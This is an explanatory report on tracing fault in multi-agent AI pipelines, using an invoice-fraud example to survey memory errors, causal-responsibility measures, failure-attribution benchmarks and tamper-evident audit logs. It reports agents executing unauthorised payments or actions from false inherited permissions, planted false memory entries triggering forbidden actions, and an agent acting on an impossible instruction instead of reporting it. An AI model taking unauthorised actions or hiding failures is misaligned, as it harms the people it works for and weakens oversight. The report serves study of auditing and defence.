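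To study such errors, the researchers had one model, the writer, keep notes on a company's history of permissions, changes and withdrawals. A different model, the executor, received only the notes and a later request, and decided whether to carry out the request. A hidden program used the full history to determine whether the company had authorised it. The researchers tested seven writers and two executors on purchasing, cybersecurity and trading.

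In one purchasing case, a buyer had permission to order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000. A manager later narrowed this to lunches only. Then a routine record, which could not change permissions, listed the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The writer copied that description into its notes, so a later $6,000 order for refreshments looked authorised.

Before the main tests, the researchers checked that both executors refused every unauthorised request when the notes were accurate. When the notes contained a false permission, the executors acted on it in 386 of 390 trials, or 99%. When the researchers replaced the faulty notes with correct ones and changed nothing else, the executors took the unauthorised action in only 1 of the 390 trials. So the executors were competent, and the errors came from the notes they inherited.

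The way the writer updated its notes mattered most. This table shows how often the executors carried out an unauthorised request.

| How the writer kept its notes | Purchasing | Cybersecurity | Trading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, from the whole history at once | 0.7% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Fixed fields, from the whole history at once | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Free text, updated step by step | 16.5% | 6.1% | 22.0% | 14.9% |
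| Fixed fields, updated step by step | 26.6% | 10.5% | 45.9% | 27.7% |

The choice of writer made less difference, except for Qwen-Plus, which led to an average rate of 23.0%. The other six writers led to average rates between 6.6% and 11.3%. The averages for the three fields of work ranged from 4.1% to 18.0%, so the field mattered more than the choice among those six writers, but not more than the choice between them and Qwen-Plus. The study does not calculate how much of the variation each factor explains. Still, an operator who finds a false permission in memory should look at how the pipeline updates its notes before blaming the model that wrote them.

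Most of the false permissions in purchasing and trading arose because the writer misread a statement that had no authority. In one test, false permissions appeared for 0.5% of unauthorised requests when nobody repeated an old permission, and for 17.5% when the history repeated it twice. In cybersecurity, the memory software usually rejected the writer's update and kept the old note, so a permission that the company had withdrawn stayed active. The writer made the first mistake, but whoever built the software chose to keep the old note without raising an alarm.

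Deleting every permission that cited an unauthorised source cut unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but it also cut the share of legitimate requests that went through from 93.1% to 53.2%. Rebuilding the notes from the full history after every three updates lowered the average rate of unauthorised actions to 4.3%, but in one purchasing test the rate reached 48.1% two updates after a rebuild.

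Giving the receiver the full history did not always help either. Executors that read it directly made no unauthorised purchases, but they carried out 33.6% of the unauthorised cybersecurity requests, a higher share than executors given any of the four kinds of notes in the table.

### Correcting a note leaves its descendants in place

Suppose an employee learns that the bank details are false and corrects the note about them. Another model may already have used that note to write "invoice ready to pay", and the correction does not change this second note.

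*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how outdated conclusions in memory affect a model's accuracy, using an invented supply-chain assistant. In each of 50 runs, a model received 24 facts, 6 of them wrong, and stored conclusions it drew from these facts. The researchers later corrected the wrong facts. The model answered 90.7% of related questions correctly when they left an outdated conclusion in memory, and 99.6% when they removed it.

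Deleting every conclusion drawn from a wrong fact would be wasteful, because only about a quarter of those conclusions needed repair. For example, a model might conclude that a delivery will be late because the port is closed and the truck has broken down, either of which would be enough to delay it. If the report about the port turns out to be false, the delivery will still be late because of the truck.

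A system can miss conclusions that have become wrong if it keeps a link between notes only when changing the linked fact alone would have changed the conclusion. This test fails when either of two facts would have been enough, as when two clerks could each have released the same payment. In the delivery example, neither fact passes, so the system would record no links. If both reports later turned out to be false, the repair would have no link to follow to the conclusion. Links chosen by this test reached only about 84% of the conclusions that had become wrong.

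Chae and colleagues proved that it is enough to keep a *certificate*, meaning a set of facts that guarantees the conclusion whatever the other facts are. The conclusion can therefore become wrong only if something in its certificate changes, and the system can then follow the link from the changed fact and work out the conclusion again. The proof assumes that the model reasons correctly from its notes and can look up all the relevant facts during the repair.

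Language models were good at choosing these links. A model that listed the facts supporting each conclusion left out about half of the connections in the longest chains of reasoning, but its links still led to 95–100% of the conclusions that needed repair. Random links, equal in number and accuracy, led to about two-thirds. On short tasks, asking a model for the links has so far used more text than the selective repairs saved. Chae and colleagues leave memory shared by several agents to future work. In a pipeline with handoffs, the model that wrote a conclusion may have been replaced by the time somebody corrects the conclusion's source, so the links have to be stored in the memory itself.

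### When model B could rely on the note

A receiver cannot check everything. In KC and Budathoki's experiment, inherited notes saved work because the receiver did not have to rediscover what the sender knew, and a rule to verify every line would waste most of that saving. A check is worth making if

cost of the check < probability that it reveals an error × loss from the error

Suppose a call to the supplier costs $10 in staff time. With $40,000 at stake, the call is worthwhile if there is more than a 1 in 4,000 chance that it will reveal a fraud. The chance is far higher than that when bank details change suddenly. If the note had been about the supplier's preferred invoice format, model B could have followed it without checking, because a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse.

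Model B cannot tell from the note alone how likely an error is. The operator can estimate this better by testing how often the pipeline loses warnings. That is a reason to hold the operator to a higher standard than Model B, and to make the check for large payments a fixed rule.

The check also has to draw on something other than the text in doubt. Cerruti and colleagues gave the same stored notes to both of their executors, and in each field of work the two made the same decision in at least 98% of cases. Similarly, Model C would probably have repeated B's mistake if it had read only B's summary.

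The note's wording also matters. "New bank details received" records that a message arrived. It neither confirms that the details are genuine nor authorises a payment. Strictly speaking, B did not rely on the note when it prepared the payment, because it added an assumption that nobody had stated.

The best defence of B is that if earlier models in this pipeline always flagged unconfirmed details, a summary without a flag would normally mean that someone had confirmed them. Employees who take over a colleague's file often reason this way. But the defence works only if the pipeline has such a convention and the summaries preserve it, and whoever designed the handoff could have ensured both. In the invoice example, the summaries did not preserve it, so the missing flag was worthless as evidence, and B had no way to know that.

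Who could have prevented the error depends on who wrote the summary. If model A had written it and left out its own caveat, A's output would have been faulty, and little in B's input would have suggested a fault. If B had written the summary from the full transcript, as receivers did in one of Ganz and colleagues' tests, the words "not yet confirmed" would have been in B's context, so we could not excuse B for lacking the information. But if one instance of B had written the summary and another had prepared the payment, the second would still have received only the shortened text, and the fault would lie in how the orchestration layer connected the two.

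In the example, the orchestration layer produced the summary, so neither A nor B could have kept the warning in. The vendor or employee who built the summarising step could have told it to preserve doubts and tested whether it did. They could also have labelled the text as an automatic summary and linked it to A's note, which would have given B a reason to check the original and a way to find it.

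Who wrote the summary is a poor guide to how far B should trust it, though. In the Claude pair, summaries by the sender led to better results than summaries by the receiver, but in the GPT pair there was no clear difference, and Ganz and colleagues do not treat the question as settled. How much B needs to check depends more on what the summary claims and how much money is at stake. If the summary had falsely stated "new bank details confirmed by telephone", B would have had a good reason to go ahead, whoever wrote it. The company would still have had a good reason to hold a $40,000 payment until it had a record of who made the call.

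## Which step caused the failure, and how reliably it can be found

After a bad payment, a company can search the trace, the recorded sequence of steps in the run, for the step that caused the loss. It needs a test for what counts as a cause, and it has to apply that test to a record that may contain more than a hundred steps. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about the test for decades. AI researchers call the search *failure attribution*, and since 2025 they have measured how often people and models get it right.

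### When two faults would each have been enough

Lawyers call Thompson's weak test for a cause the *but-for test*. An event passes if the outcome would not have happened without it. In the original invoice example, the summariser's omission, C's approval and the operator's missing rule all pass, assuming model B would have held the payment after seeing the words "not yet confirmed".

Suppose instead that model B pays invoices even when a note warns that the bank details are unconfirmed. If the summary had kept the warning, B would still have prepared the payment, so the omission fails the but-for test. B's habit of ignoring warnings fails it too, because the summary contained no warning and a more careful model would also have paid. Under this test, neither fault counts as a cause, although the payment required at least one of them.

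Hart and Honoré's test, which Thompson used against the excuse of being replaceable, solves this problem by setting aside the other sufficient fault. If B had heeded warnings, the payment would have happened only with the omission, so the omission was a cause. B's habit of ignoring warnings was a cause for the same reason. The legal scholar Richard Wright later developed the idea into the NESS test, which defines a cause as a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions.

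In a pipeline it can be hard to say what setting a fault aside would involve, because each step changes what later models receive. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl deal with this by writing an equation for every event that depends on others. The result is a *structural model*, which specifies what would happen under any combination of changes. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews their definition of a cause and compares it with Wright's. The changed invoice example needs three variables:

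- S = 1 if the summary drops the warning
- B = 1 if model B ignores warnings
- C = 1 if model C approves the payment

The money goes out (P = 1) according to this equation:

P = C × max(S, B)

In the changed example, all three variables equal 1. Roughly, Halpern and Pearl count an event as a cause if changing it would change the outcome under some setting of the other variables, which need not be their actual setting. They also require that the outcome still occur under that setting if the event stays as it was, and that the description of the event include nothing superfluous. If we set B to 0, S determines whether the money goes out, so the omission is a cause. B is also a cause, because it determines the outcome if we set S to 0. So is C, which determines the outcome without any change to the other variables.

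Halpern also discusses a refinement that takes into account how normal each event was, since people more readily call an event a cause if it was unusual. This fits Thompson's remark that we look for whoever departed from what we expect.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Counting every cause equally is unhelpful when there are many of them. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore give each cause a *degree of responsibility*:

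degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

An event's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the event makes the difference. For example, if a candidate wins an 11-voter election 6 to 5, each of the six winning votes made the difference, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch before one voter's choice mattered, so k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6.

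These are the degrees in the changed invoice example:

| Event | Other changes needed first | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| C approves the payment | None | 1 |
| The summary drops the warning | One: B heeds warnings | 1/2 |
| B ignores warnings | One: the summary keeps the warning | 1/2 |

The degrees add up to 2. If we add the operator's missing rule to the model, it also gets a 1, since a phone call would have stopped the payment, and the total rises to 3. Each degree measures how close one event came to making the difference by itself, so the degrees can't be used as shares to divide up the $40,000.

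*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) proposes a measure that compares the parties with each other. It objects that Chockler and Halpern look only at the smallest set of changes. In one of its examples, their measure gives three players 1/2 each, although one player belongs to both responsible pairs and the other two belong to only one each.

The alternative uses the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a result among the members of a group. In a simple version, the summariser, B and C correct their mistakes one at a time, in each of the six possible orders. C's correction stops the payment in four orders, the summariser's in one and B's in one. Their shares are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which add up to 1. If we include the operator's missing rule, C's share falls to 5/12 although C did nothing different, while C's degree of responsibility would still be 1.

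These numbers don't measure fault. The summariser's omission has a degree of 1 in the original example, where B heeds warnings, but 1/2 in the changed example, although the summariser did the same thing in both. C gets a 1 whether it overlooked an obvious sign of fraud or had nothing suspicious to look at. The result also depends on how we describe the event. B's habit of ignoring warnings gets 1/2, but B's act of preparing the payment gets 1, because without it C would have had nothing to approve.

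Chockler and Halpern define a person's *degree of blame* as the degree of responsibility that the person should expect to have, given their beliefs. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) illustrates this with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one of them has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

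In the original invoice example, suppose the vendor of the orchestration layer believed that the checking model would stop four out of five payments to unconfirmed accounts. In those four cases a lost warning would cause no loss, and in the fifth it would have a degree of responsibility of 1:

degree of blame = (4/5 × 0) + (1/5 × 1) = 1/5

A vendor who never tested anything and assumed that C would stop every bad payment would get a degree of blame of 0. To avoid rewarding this carelessness, we can calculate blame from the beliefs a careful vendor would have had, in line with Thompson's view that negligent ignorance is no excuse. But the result still doesn't account for whether the vendor had a duty to preserve warnings.

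### What AI researchers mean by the failing step

Engineers usually want to know which step to repair, so most AI researchers define failure attribution to give one answer. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) look for the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the original invoice example, this is the summariser's omission; Model A's note came earlier but was not a mistake.

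*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the failing step as the earliest one at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, the paper attributes the failure to that agent. By this definition, the failing step is C's approval, because C could have stopped the payment until then.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) allows more than one step to count as a cause. The system replaces each step in turn and works out what would have happened afterwards. A step scores 1 if any of three replacements leads to success, and 0 otherwise. The steps taken by the summariser, B and C would all score 1. Model A's step might score 1 too, although its note was accurate. If A had written "do not pay until confirmed", the summary might have kept those words and B might have held the payment. A score of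 1 therefore means that a different action at that step would have prevented the failure, whether or not the original action was wrong.

| Definition | If B would have heeded the warning | If B would have ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | Summariser | Summariser or B |
| Step at which failure became inevitable | C | C |
| Any step whose replacement prevents the failure | Summariser, B, C and perhaps A | B, C and perhaps A |

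The decisive error in the last column depends on how the steps after the correction are treated. In the formal definition by Zhang and colleagues, the later actions are also changed "to ensure correctness". B would then behave properly once the summary contained the warning, so the omission would remain the decisive error. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same definition but reruns the later steps. B would ignore the warning again and C would approve the payment again, so the decisive error would be B's. In a dispute, the vendor of the summariser and the provider of model B could each choose the definition that assigns the decisive error to the other's system.

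Sometimes there is no decisive error because no single correction is enough. If a payment has both the wrong account number and the wrong amount, correcting either one still leaves a bad payment. In such cases, Wang, Wang and colleagues (*DCFA*, 2026) choose the step whose correction reduces the failure most. That works if some failures are worse than others. Sending $40,000 to a fraudster is worse than paying the right supplier $400 too much, so they would choose the step that introduced the wrong account.

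All of these definitions also depend on what counts as a fair correction. A replacement for B's step that relied on knowing the account belonged to a fraudster would stop the payment, but B did not know this. Bonagiri and colleagues showed the correct answer to the model that wrote their replacements and told it not to use the answer directly. When they withheld the answer, performance fell by 21 percentage points on a set of difficult web-search questions and by 6 points on medical ones, but did not fall on programming or arithmetic. Some steps in the web searches may therefore have looked responsible only because the replacement used information the agent never had.

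### How often automated methods find the right step

To test automated methods, Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed attempts by teams of AI agents to answer real-world questions. Some attempts came from teams that software had assembled automatically, and these had at most 10 steps. The others came from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand, and had up to 130 steps. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each case. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

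The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the error in the logs by reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the error. Reading the whole log at once worked best for identifying the agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Going step by step was best for finding the step, but it was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 11.6% for random guessing. In logs of 93 steps or more, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

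Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested several of them on Who&When by simply asking for the failing step. Claude Opus 5 found the responsible agent in 82.1% of the long, hand-crafted cases and the failing step in 35.7%. It found the agent in 66.7% of the short cases and the step in 50.8%. The percentages for the long cases fit a test set of only 28 runs, which would mean Opus 5 found the agent in 23 runs and the step in 10. The older Opus 4.8 found the step in one more run, so small differences between these models mean little.

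Other researchers have tried to improve on asking directly which step caused the failure. *AgenTracer* describes a small model trained on more than 2,000 failures with a known decisive error. To create these examples, the researchers either tried corrections in a failed run until one rescued it, or inserted a mistake into a successful run. In one test, a team of agents had to find the region with the highest sales of infant formula. Without this training, the same model blamed a programming error at step 6. The trained model traced the failure to step 2, where the web-search agent had fetched a file with the wrong date. This error was not visible in the log until step 11.

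*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, November 2026) describes a method that works backwards from the final result. It follows handoffs between agents, along with numbers, names and phrases that appear in more than one step, so the model has to read closely only the steps linked to the result. With three models, the method found the step that caused the failure in 44.6% to 46.7% of all Who&When cases and the agent responsible in 64.7% to 69.6%.

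The table compares results on the long cases alone.

| Method | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Best GPT-4o methods, 2025 | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| *AgenTracer*'s trained model, 2025 | 69.1% | 20.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly, October 2026 | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| *CoLFA* with Claude Sonnet 5.5, November 2026 | 65.5% | 32.8% |

The comparison is approximate because Zheng and colleagues seem to have used about half of the long cases, and some of the methods had access to the correct answer to the original question. The agent responsible is also easier to find than the step, partly because the web browser agent made more decisive errors in these runs than any other agent.

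Who&When may still be easier than some real investigations. Luo and colleagues also tested their method on LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. The method found the exact step in only 21.8% to 23.6% of runs, depending on the model. When they counted any answer within five steps of the right one as correct, the rate was still only 32.8% to 36.2%.

### Whether models know more than they report

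Zheng and colleagues suspected that models contain more information about the failing step than their answers show. They tested this on seven small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families using *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers trained to detect something from a model's internal activity. The probe scored every step in a log, and the researchers took the highest-scoring step as its prediction of the failing step.

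For every model, the probes found the failing step more often than the best prompt did, on both the short and the long cases. With the largest Qwen model, for example, the best prompt found 14.3% of the failing steps in the short cases, while a probe found 47.6%.

The researchers then connected the parts of each model that seemed to locate the failing step to the parts that write the answer. The same Qwen model then named the right step in 30.2% of the short cases. All seven models did better than with their best prompt, which is some evidence that they had not been fully using information they already had.

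But the comparison gave the probes an advantage, because they learned from labelled examples in Who&When and the prompted models had none. A probe might partly learn which kinds of step the experts tended to choose, such as steps by a certain agent. The researchers also did not test probes on models like Opus 5, whose internal activity only the provider can access. An operator investigating a lost payment usually has to rely on what such a model writes.

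### What the log leaves out

Some errors remain hard to find because the log omits what the agents received. Who&When records each agent's output, but not the full instructions and context behind it. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably identify the cause in at least 21% of the cases in Who&When. In the invoice example, such a log would include B's payment but might not show that B had received only the summary.

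To measure how much complete traces help, Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs with complete traces in a benchmark called TraceElephant. With these traces, their best method that did not rerun the system identified the agent responsible for the failure in 65.9% of cases and the step that caused it in 30.3%. With only the agents' outputs, the same method identified the agent in about 54% of cases and the step in about 17%. With complete traces and the ability to rerun the system to check its answers, it identified the step in 33.3% of cases but was hardly better at identifying the agent.

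The method was also worse at finding early errors. In runs by Magentic-One, it found only 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of the run, compared with 52% in the last third. Late errors often produced a visible contradiction or a crash, while early ones had no obvious effect until much later. A warning lost near the start of a long task is probably among the harder errors to trace.

The experts who labelled these runs also disagreed with one another at times. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, their first answers scored 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step did. They had complete traces and a shared definition, so careful investigators in a real dispute could also reach different conclusions.

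### When one step is the wrong answer

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, argue that it often makes no sense to look for a single failing step. They reviewed 29 of the long Who&When cases and found that the label was uncertain in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine, the agents had made several attempts with different plans, and each attempt had failed for its own reasons. In five, the fault lay in how two agents worked together. In one case, a supervising agent told a web-browsing agent to click a button that did not exist, and the web-browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven of the 14 cases, Ma and colleagues could find no clear error at the labelled step.

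GPT-5's answer matched the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones, so doubtful labels explain part of the low accuracy on this benchmark. The original prompt explains another part. When Ma and colleagues numbered the steps and repeated the experts' guidelines in the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy on the long cases rose from 6% to 24%. Labels and prompts do not fully explain the low accuracy, because GPT-5 still missed almost half of the clear cases.

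Ma and colleagues tested the guesses instead of comparing them with labels. Their system changed an instruction or a plan at the suspected step, kept everything before it, and ran the rest again three times. At least two successful reruns confirmed the guess. If the agents followed the new instruction and still made little progress, the guess was probably wrong. In one such case, the system had concluded that an agent could not find a file. The agent had already opened it, and telling it to open the file again did not help.

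On the two harder sets of tasks, 58% and 67% of the tests were inconclusive, often because an agent could not carry out the change. For example, one agent was told to go straight to the bottom of a web page but could scroll only one screen at a time. On an easier set, 29% were inconclusive.

In the invoice example, an investigator could restore the words "not yet confirmed" to the summary and run B and C again. In a separate test, the investigator could keep the faulty summary and tell C to compare the new account number with the old one. If each change stopped the payment, the company could make both without deciding which step was the single cause.

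### Counting repairs and new mistakes

Another way to compare models is to check the work before and after each one handles it. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) did this with three models in a row. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor worked on the question with that answer in view, and a critic reviewed the result. The study used 673 questions and eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

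Barrak counted a *repair* when a model corrected a wrong answer, and a *harm* when it changed a right answer to a wrong one.

| Model | Role | Repair rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Executor | 10.01% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Critic | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | Executor | 2.28% | 1.33% |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 5.20% | 0.89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Executor | 1.27% | 0.25% |
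| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Critic | 2.66% | 0.25% |

Repairs were more common than harm in every row, so the later models helped on balance on these questions. Barrak concludes that Claude was an excellent executor, but its high repair rate may partly reflect the models it followed, because a model can repair only the errors it receives. GPT-4o made the most mistakes as planner, and Claude sometimes took over from it as executor, but Gemini never did.

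Barrak also found that most failures began with the planner, but this follows partly from how Barrak attributed errors. If the planner gave a wrong answer and neither of the other models corrected it, the error was counted as the planner's. Chen and colleagues would probably have attributed many of the same failures to the critic, whose job was to catch mistakes.

This kind of count requires knowing the right answer at every stage. In the invoice example, the right answer was to hold the payment. Model A's note was correct, the summariser did harm, and B and C failed to repair it. The company could see this only after it discovered the fraud, but it could measure repair and harm in advance by running its pipeline on invented invoices, some of them fraudulent. A checking model that rarely repairs anything in such a test gives little protection, and one that does more harm than good should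 be replaced.

### Good enough for debugging, too weak for blame

Engineers can use a method that is often wrong, because they can test each suggestion and drop the ones that fail. They can also look for patterns across cases. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o often named the wrong agent in individual cases, but all three methods correctly identified the agent that failed most often across the long cases. Similarly, a company that investigates a hundred failed invoices could learn that its summaries are the main problem, even if many of the individual findings were wrong.

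There is some direct evidence that this kind of feedback helps. Three existing systems performed 4.8% to 14.2% better when given explanations from the *AgenTracer* model. Luo and colleagues have not yet tested whether correcting the steps their method finds would make the failed tasks succeed.

Good accuracy on average is not enough for assigning blame, because in an individual case a vendor may have to pay for an error that somebody else made. If Opus 5's results on the long cases carried over to real disputes, it would identify the wrong agent in about one in six cases and the wrong step in almost two in three. A better model would not fully solve this problem, because the benchmarks measure agreement with experts who had to choose one step under one definition, and another definition can change the finding from the summariser to C.

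A rerun is better evidence than a model's opinion about the log. Because models do not always give the same output, the investigator should run the task many times. If the pipeline pays the fraudster in 90 out of 100 runs with the original summary, but in only 20 when the summary includes the warning, then losing the warning made the payment much more likely. The vendor could still argue that this particular payment might have gone out anyway, and courts have their own rules for causes that nobody can prove. If the pipeline pays in 90 runs out of 100 with or without the warning, the vendor has a much stronger defence, and the company should look at B and C instead.

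Even a reliable rerun establishes only what caused the payment, not who is to blame for it. The trace also has no step for the operator's missing rule, so methods that choose among agents and steps can only pick out the summariser, B or C. An operator who used one of these methods to decide who was at fault would always find some part of the pipeline, and never its own decision to let the pipeline pay new accounts without a phone call. An investigator can test that decision by adding a confirmation rule and running the task again, but has to think of it without any help from the trace.

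## Which records make attribution possible

Suppose the company in the invoice example hires an investigator. The bank and the accounting system have the payment and model C's approval on file, so those are easy to find. The investigator can reconstruct the earlier steps only from what the pipeline saved while it was running.

### What the investigator needs to know

The investigator starts with model B, which prepared the payment, and works backwards. B's output could look the same whether it ignored a warning or never received one, so the record needs to include the exact text B received.

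Because that text is a summary without a warning, the investigator needs to know which model or program wrote it and under what instructions. A vendor that told the summariser to stay under 30 words is in a weaker position than one that told it to preserve doubts. The record also needs to link the summary to its *parent*, the note it was based on. Without that link, the investigator might reasonably conclude that nobody had doubted the bank details.

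The record needs the exact version of each model, not just a short name such as "haiku", so that the investigator can rerun the task with the same models.

The reason for the switch matters because different parties can cause one. If B took over because the operator had set a router to save money, the operator chose that risk. If a provider's classifier flagged something in the fraudster's email and moved the task to a weaker model, the operator may not have known that B was running.

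Finally, the investigator needs records of what B was allowed to do, who had to approve the payment, and what C saw before approving it. If the pipeline also saves the full set of rules in force at each payment, the investigator could see whether a rule was missing. For example, the company might have had a rule for payments above $50,000 but none for changed bank details.

### Five conditions for an audit

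Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what has to be true of a record before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict on something an AI agent did. They write the verdict as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

and connect each part to a property of the record:

- *Action recoverability* (s, the action): the log contains each important action in enough detail to reconstruct it. "B called the payment tool" is not enough without the amount and the account number.
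- *Lifecycle coverage* (c, the context): the log also covers retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs. A payment that C first rejected and then approved is different from one that C approved at once.
- *Policy checkability* (ν, whether the action followed the rules): an auditor can work out from the log alone whether someone broke a rule.
- *Responsibility attribution* (r, the responsible component or chain): the log links the component that acted to whoever delegated the task to it, back to the person or organisation that started it.
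- *Evidence integrity* (σ, the protection of the record): the auditor can tell whether anyone has changed the log.

Each property has its own measures. For action recoverability, *coverage* is the share of important actions that appear in the log, and *fidelity* is the share of the necessary details that the log preserves for those actions. If a log lists all 100 of a company's payments but has only one of the four details needed for each, its coverage is 100% and its fidelity is 25%. None of the existing approaches that Nian and colleagues reviewed had all five properties. Retries, fallbacks and handoffs were among the most common omissions, which makes a model switch harder to investigate.

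### One missing field

Nian and colleagues also prove a simple proposition. Let π be a rule and F the set of fields needed to check it. If even one field in F is missing from every relevant entry, then

π(log) = undecidable

however many other events the log contains. They admit that this is "not a deep result", but it has a practical consequence. Suppose the company had required an employee to confirm every new account. To check one payment against that rule, an auditor needs the account number, whether the account was new, and who confirmed it. If the software never saved confirmations, a million log entries would not reveal whether anyone had followed the rule.

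An empty field causes a similar problem. If the log has no confirmation for the fraudster's account, either nobody confirmed it or somebody did and the software failed to save it. Model B faced the same ambiguity when it read a summary without a warning. Recording "confirmed by: nobody" when nobody has confirmed the account solves this.

Policy checkability is the share of an organisation's rules that an auditor can check from the log, and by convention it equals 1 if there are no rules. In the invoice example, a company that never set a confirmation rule would therefore get a perfect score. To judge whether the rules were adequate, an auditor has to compare them with something outside the log, such as normal practice among companies that pay suppliers.

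### Protection against tampering

After a loss, somebody may be tempted to add "not yet confirmed" to the stored copy of the summary. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection against this:

| Level | How the system stores the log | What happens if someone adds the missing words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary editable file or database | Nobody can tell |
| 1 | Append-only: nobody can delete or reorder entries | A change inside an entry may still go unnoticed |
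| 2 | Hash-chained: each entry is linked to the one before it | The links after the changed entry no longer match |
| 3 | Signed: a digital signature covers each entry or batch | An outsider can detect the change without trusting the original system |

A *hash* is a short code computed from a piece of text, and changing one word of the text changes the code. Signing a log proves only that nobody has changed it since the signing, so a company that first signs its logs on the day it discovers the fraud can't use the signatures to prove that nobody altered the logs in the weeks before.

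### What current systems lack and what better records cost

Nian and colleagues ran their own scanner on the code of six well-known open-source agent projects to see how far real systems are from this standard. The scanner produced 617 security findings and classified 269 of them as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from a model without checking it.

This is indirect evidence about records, because whether a system checks its input doesn't determine how much it logs. The number may also be too high. When the researchers used a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic sorting classified 615 of 680 findings as probable false alarms, mostly because the scanner had flagged powers that OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions. For the six projects, 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence group.

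The evidence on delay is more direct. Nian and colleagues describe a program called Aegis that holds each tool call while it checks the call against the operator's rules, then allows it, blocks it or asks a person to decide. It also saves a signed, hash-chained record of the call and the decision. In 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the median delay adds less than 1% even to a fast response. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped about 6 of 500 harmless calls.

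The delay is therefore a poor reason to go without signed records, although this figure also comes from a tool that some of the same researchers built, and it doesn't include storage. Aegis also omits some of the information needed to trace a handoff. It records which component made the call but only part of the chain that led to it. In the invoice example, it would record that B had requested the payment, but might not record that B was continuing A's work from another program's summary.

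### Memory entries that carry their history

Entries in shared memory can fill gaps in the record of how an error arose. In *MAP-Graph*, a memory system designed by Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), each entry has an identifier, its text, the agent that owns it, a setting for who may see it, and references to its sources and parent entries. It can also have a label showing how much to trust it. The system links entries to the agents that wrote them and the actions that used them.

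With these links, software can follow the history of an entry instead of judging it by its text alone. The summary in the invoice example would lead back to A's note, and the note to the fraudster's email. When a model searches the memory, MAP-Graph first removes any entry that the model has no permission to read. It ranks the rest by

score = relevance × trust

where the trust value depends on everything the entry came from. For example, an untrusted source anywhere in the entry's history cuts its trust value to a quarter. Before an important action, the system looks at the history again, and it blocks a high-risk action if any supporting entry has an untrusted, private or withdrawn source.

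The researchers tested this on 2,700 invented tasks in office work, programming and research. MAP-Graph allowed an action that it should have stopped in 1.5% of tasks. The best alternative, which attached the same labels to each entry but did not check the entry's parents, did so in 20.8%. On tasks where someone had planted false information, the alternative took a forbidden action 36% of the time and MAP-Graph never did. MAP-Graph's main success rate of 95% overstates how often it chose exactly the right response, which was in 73% of tasks, because the main rate counts any cautious response as a success when the right answer was not to proceed.

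The links did little to prevent forbidden actions unless the software checked them before acting. When the researchers removed that check and kept everything else, forbidden actions rose to 27.0% of tasks, about the same as with ordinary shared memory. A company that stores the history of every note but doesn't check it before acting would have an easier investigation, but would probably still lose the $40,000.

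MAP-Graph also depends on labels that somebody else has to provide. The test tasks came with sources already marked as untrusted or private. In the invoice example, the fraudster's email appeared to come from a regular supplier, so a careless pipeline might have labelled it as trusted, and the system would then have passed that label on to the summary. The parent links connect a new entry to everything the agent retrieved and could see, whether or not the agent relied on it. An investigator who finds A's note among the parents of a later entry therefore knows that the note was available, but still has to find out whether it affected the entry.

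### When only the final text survives

Sometimes the log is gone, or an employee has copied an AI-written report into an email without its records. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes *implicit execution tracing*, which embeds a hidden record of authorship in the text itself.

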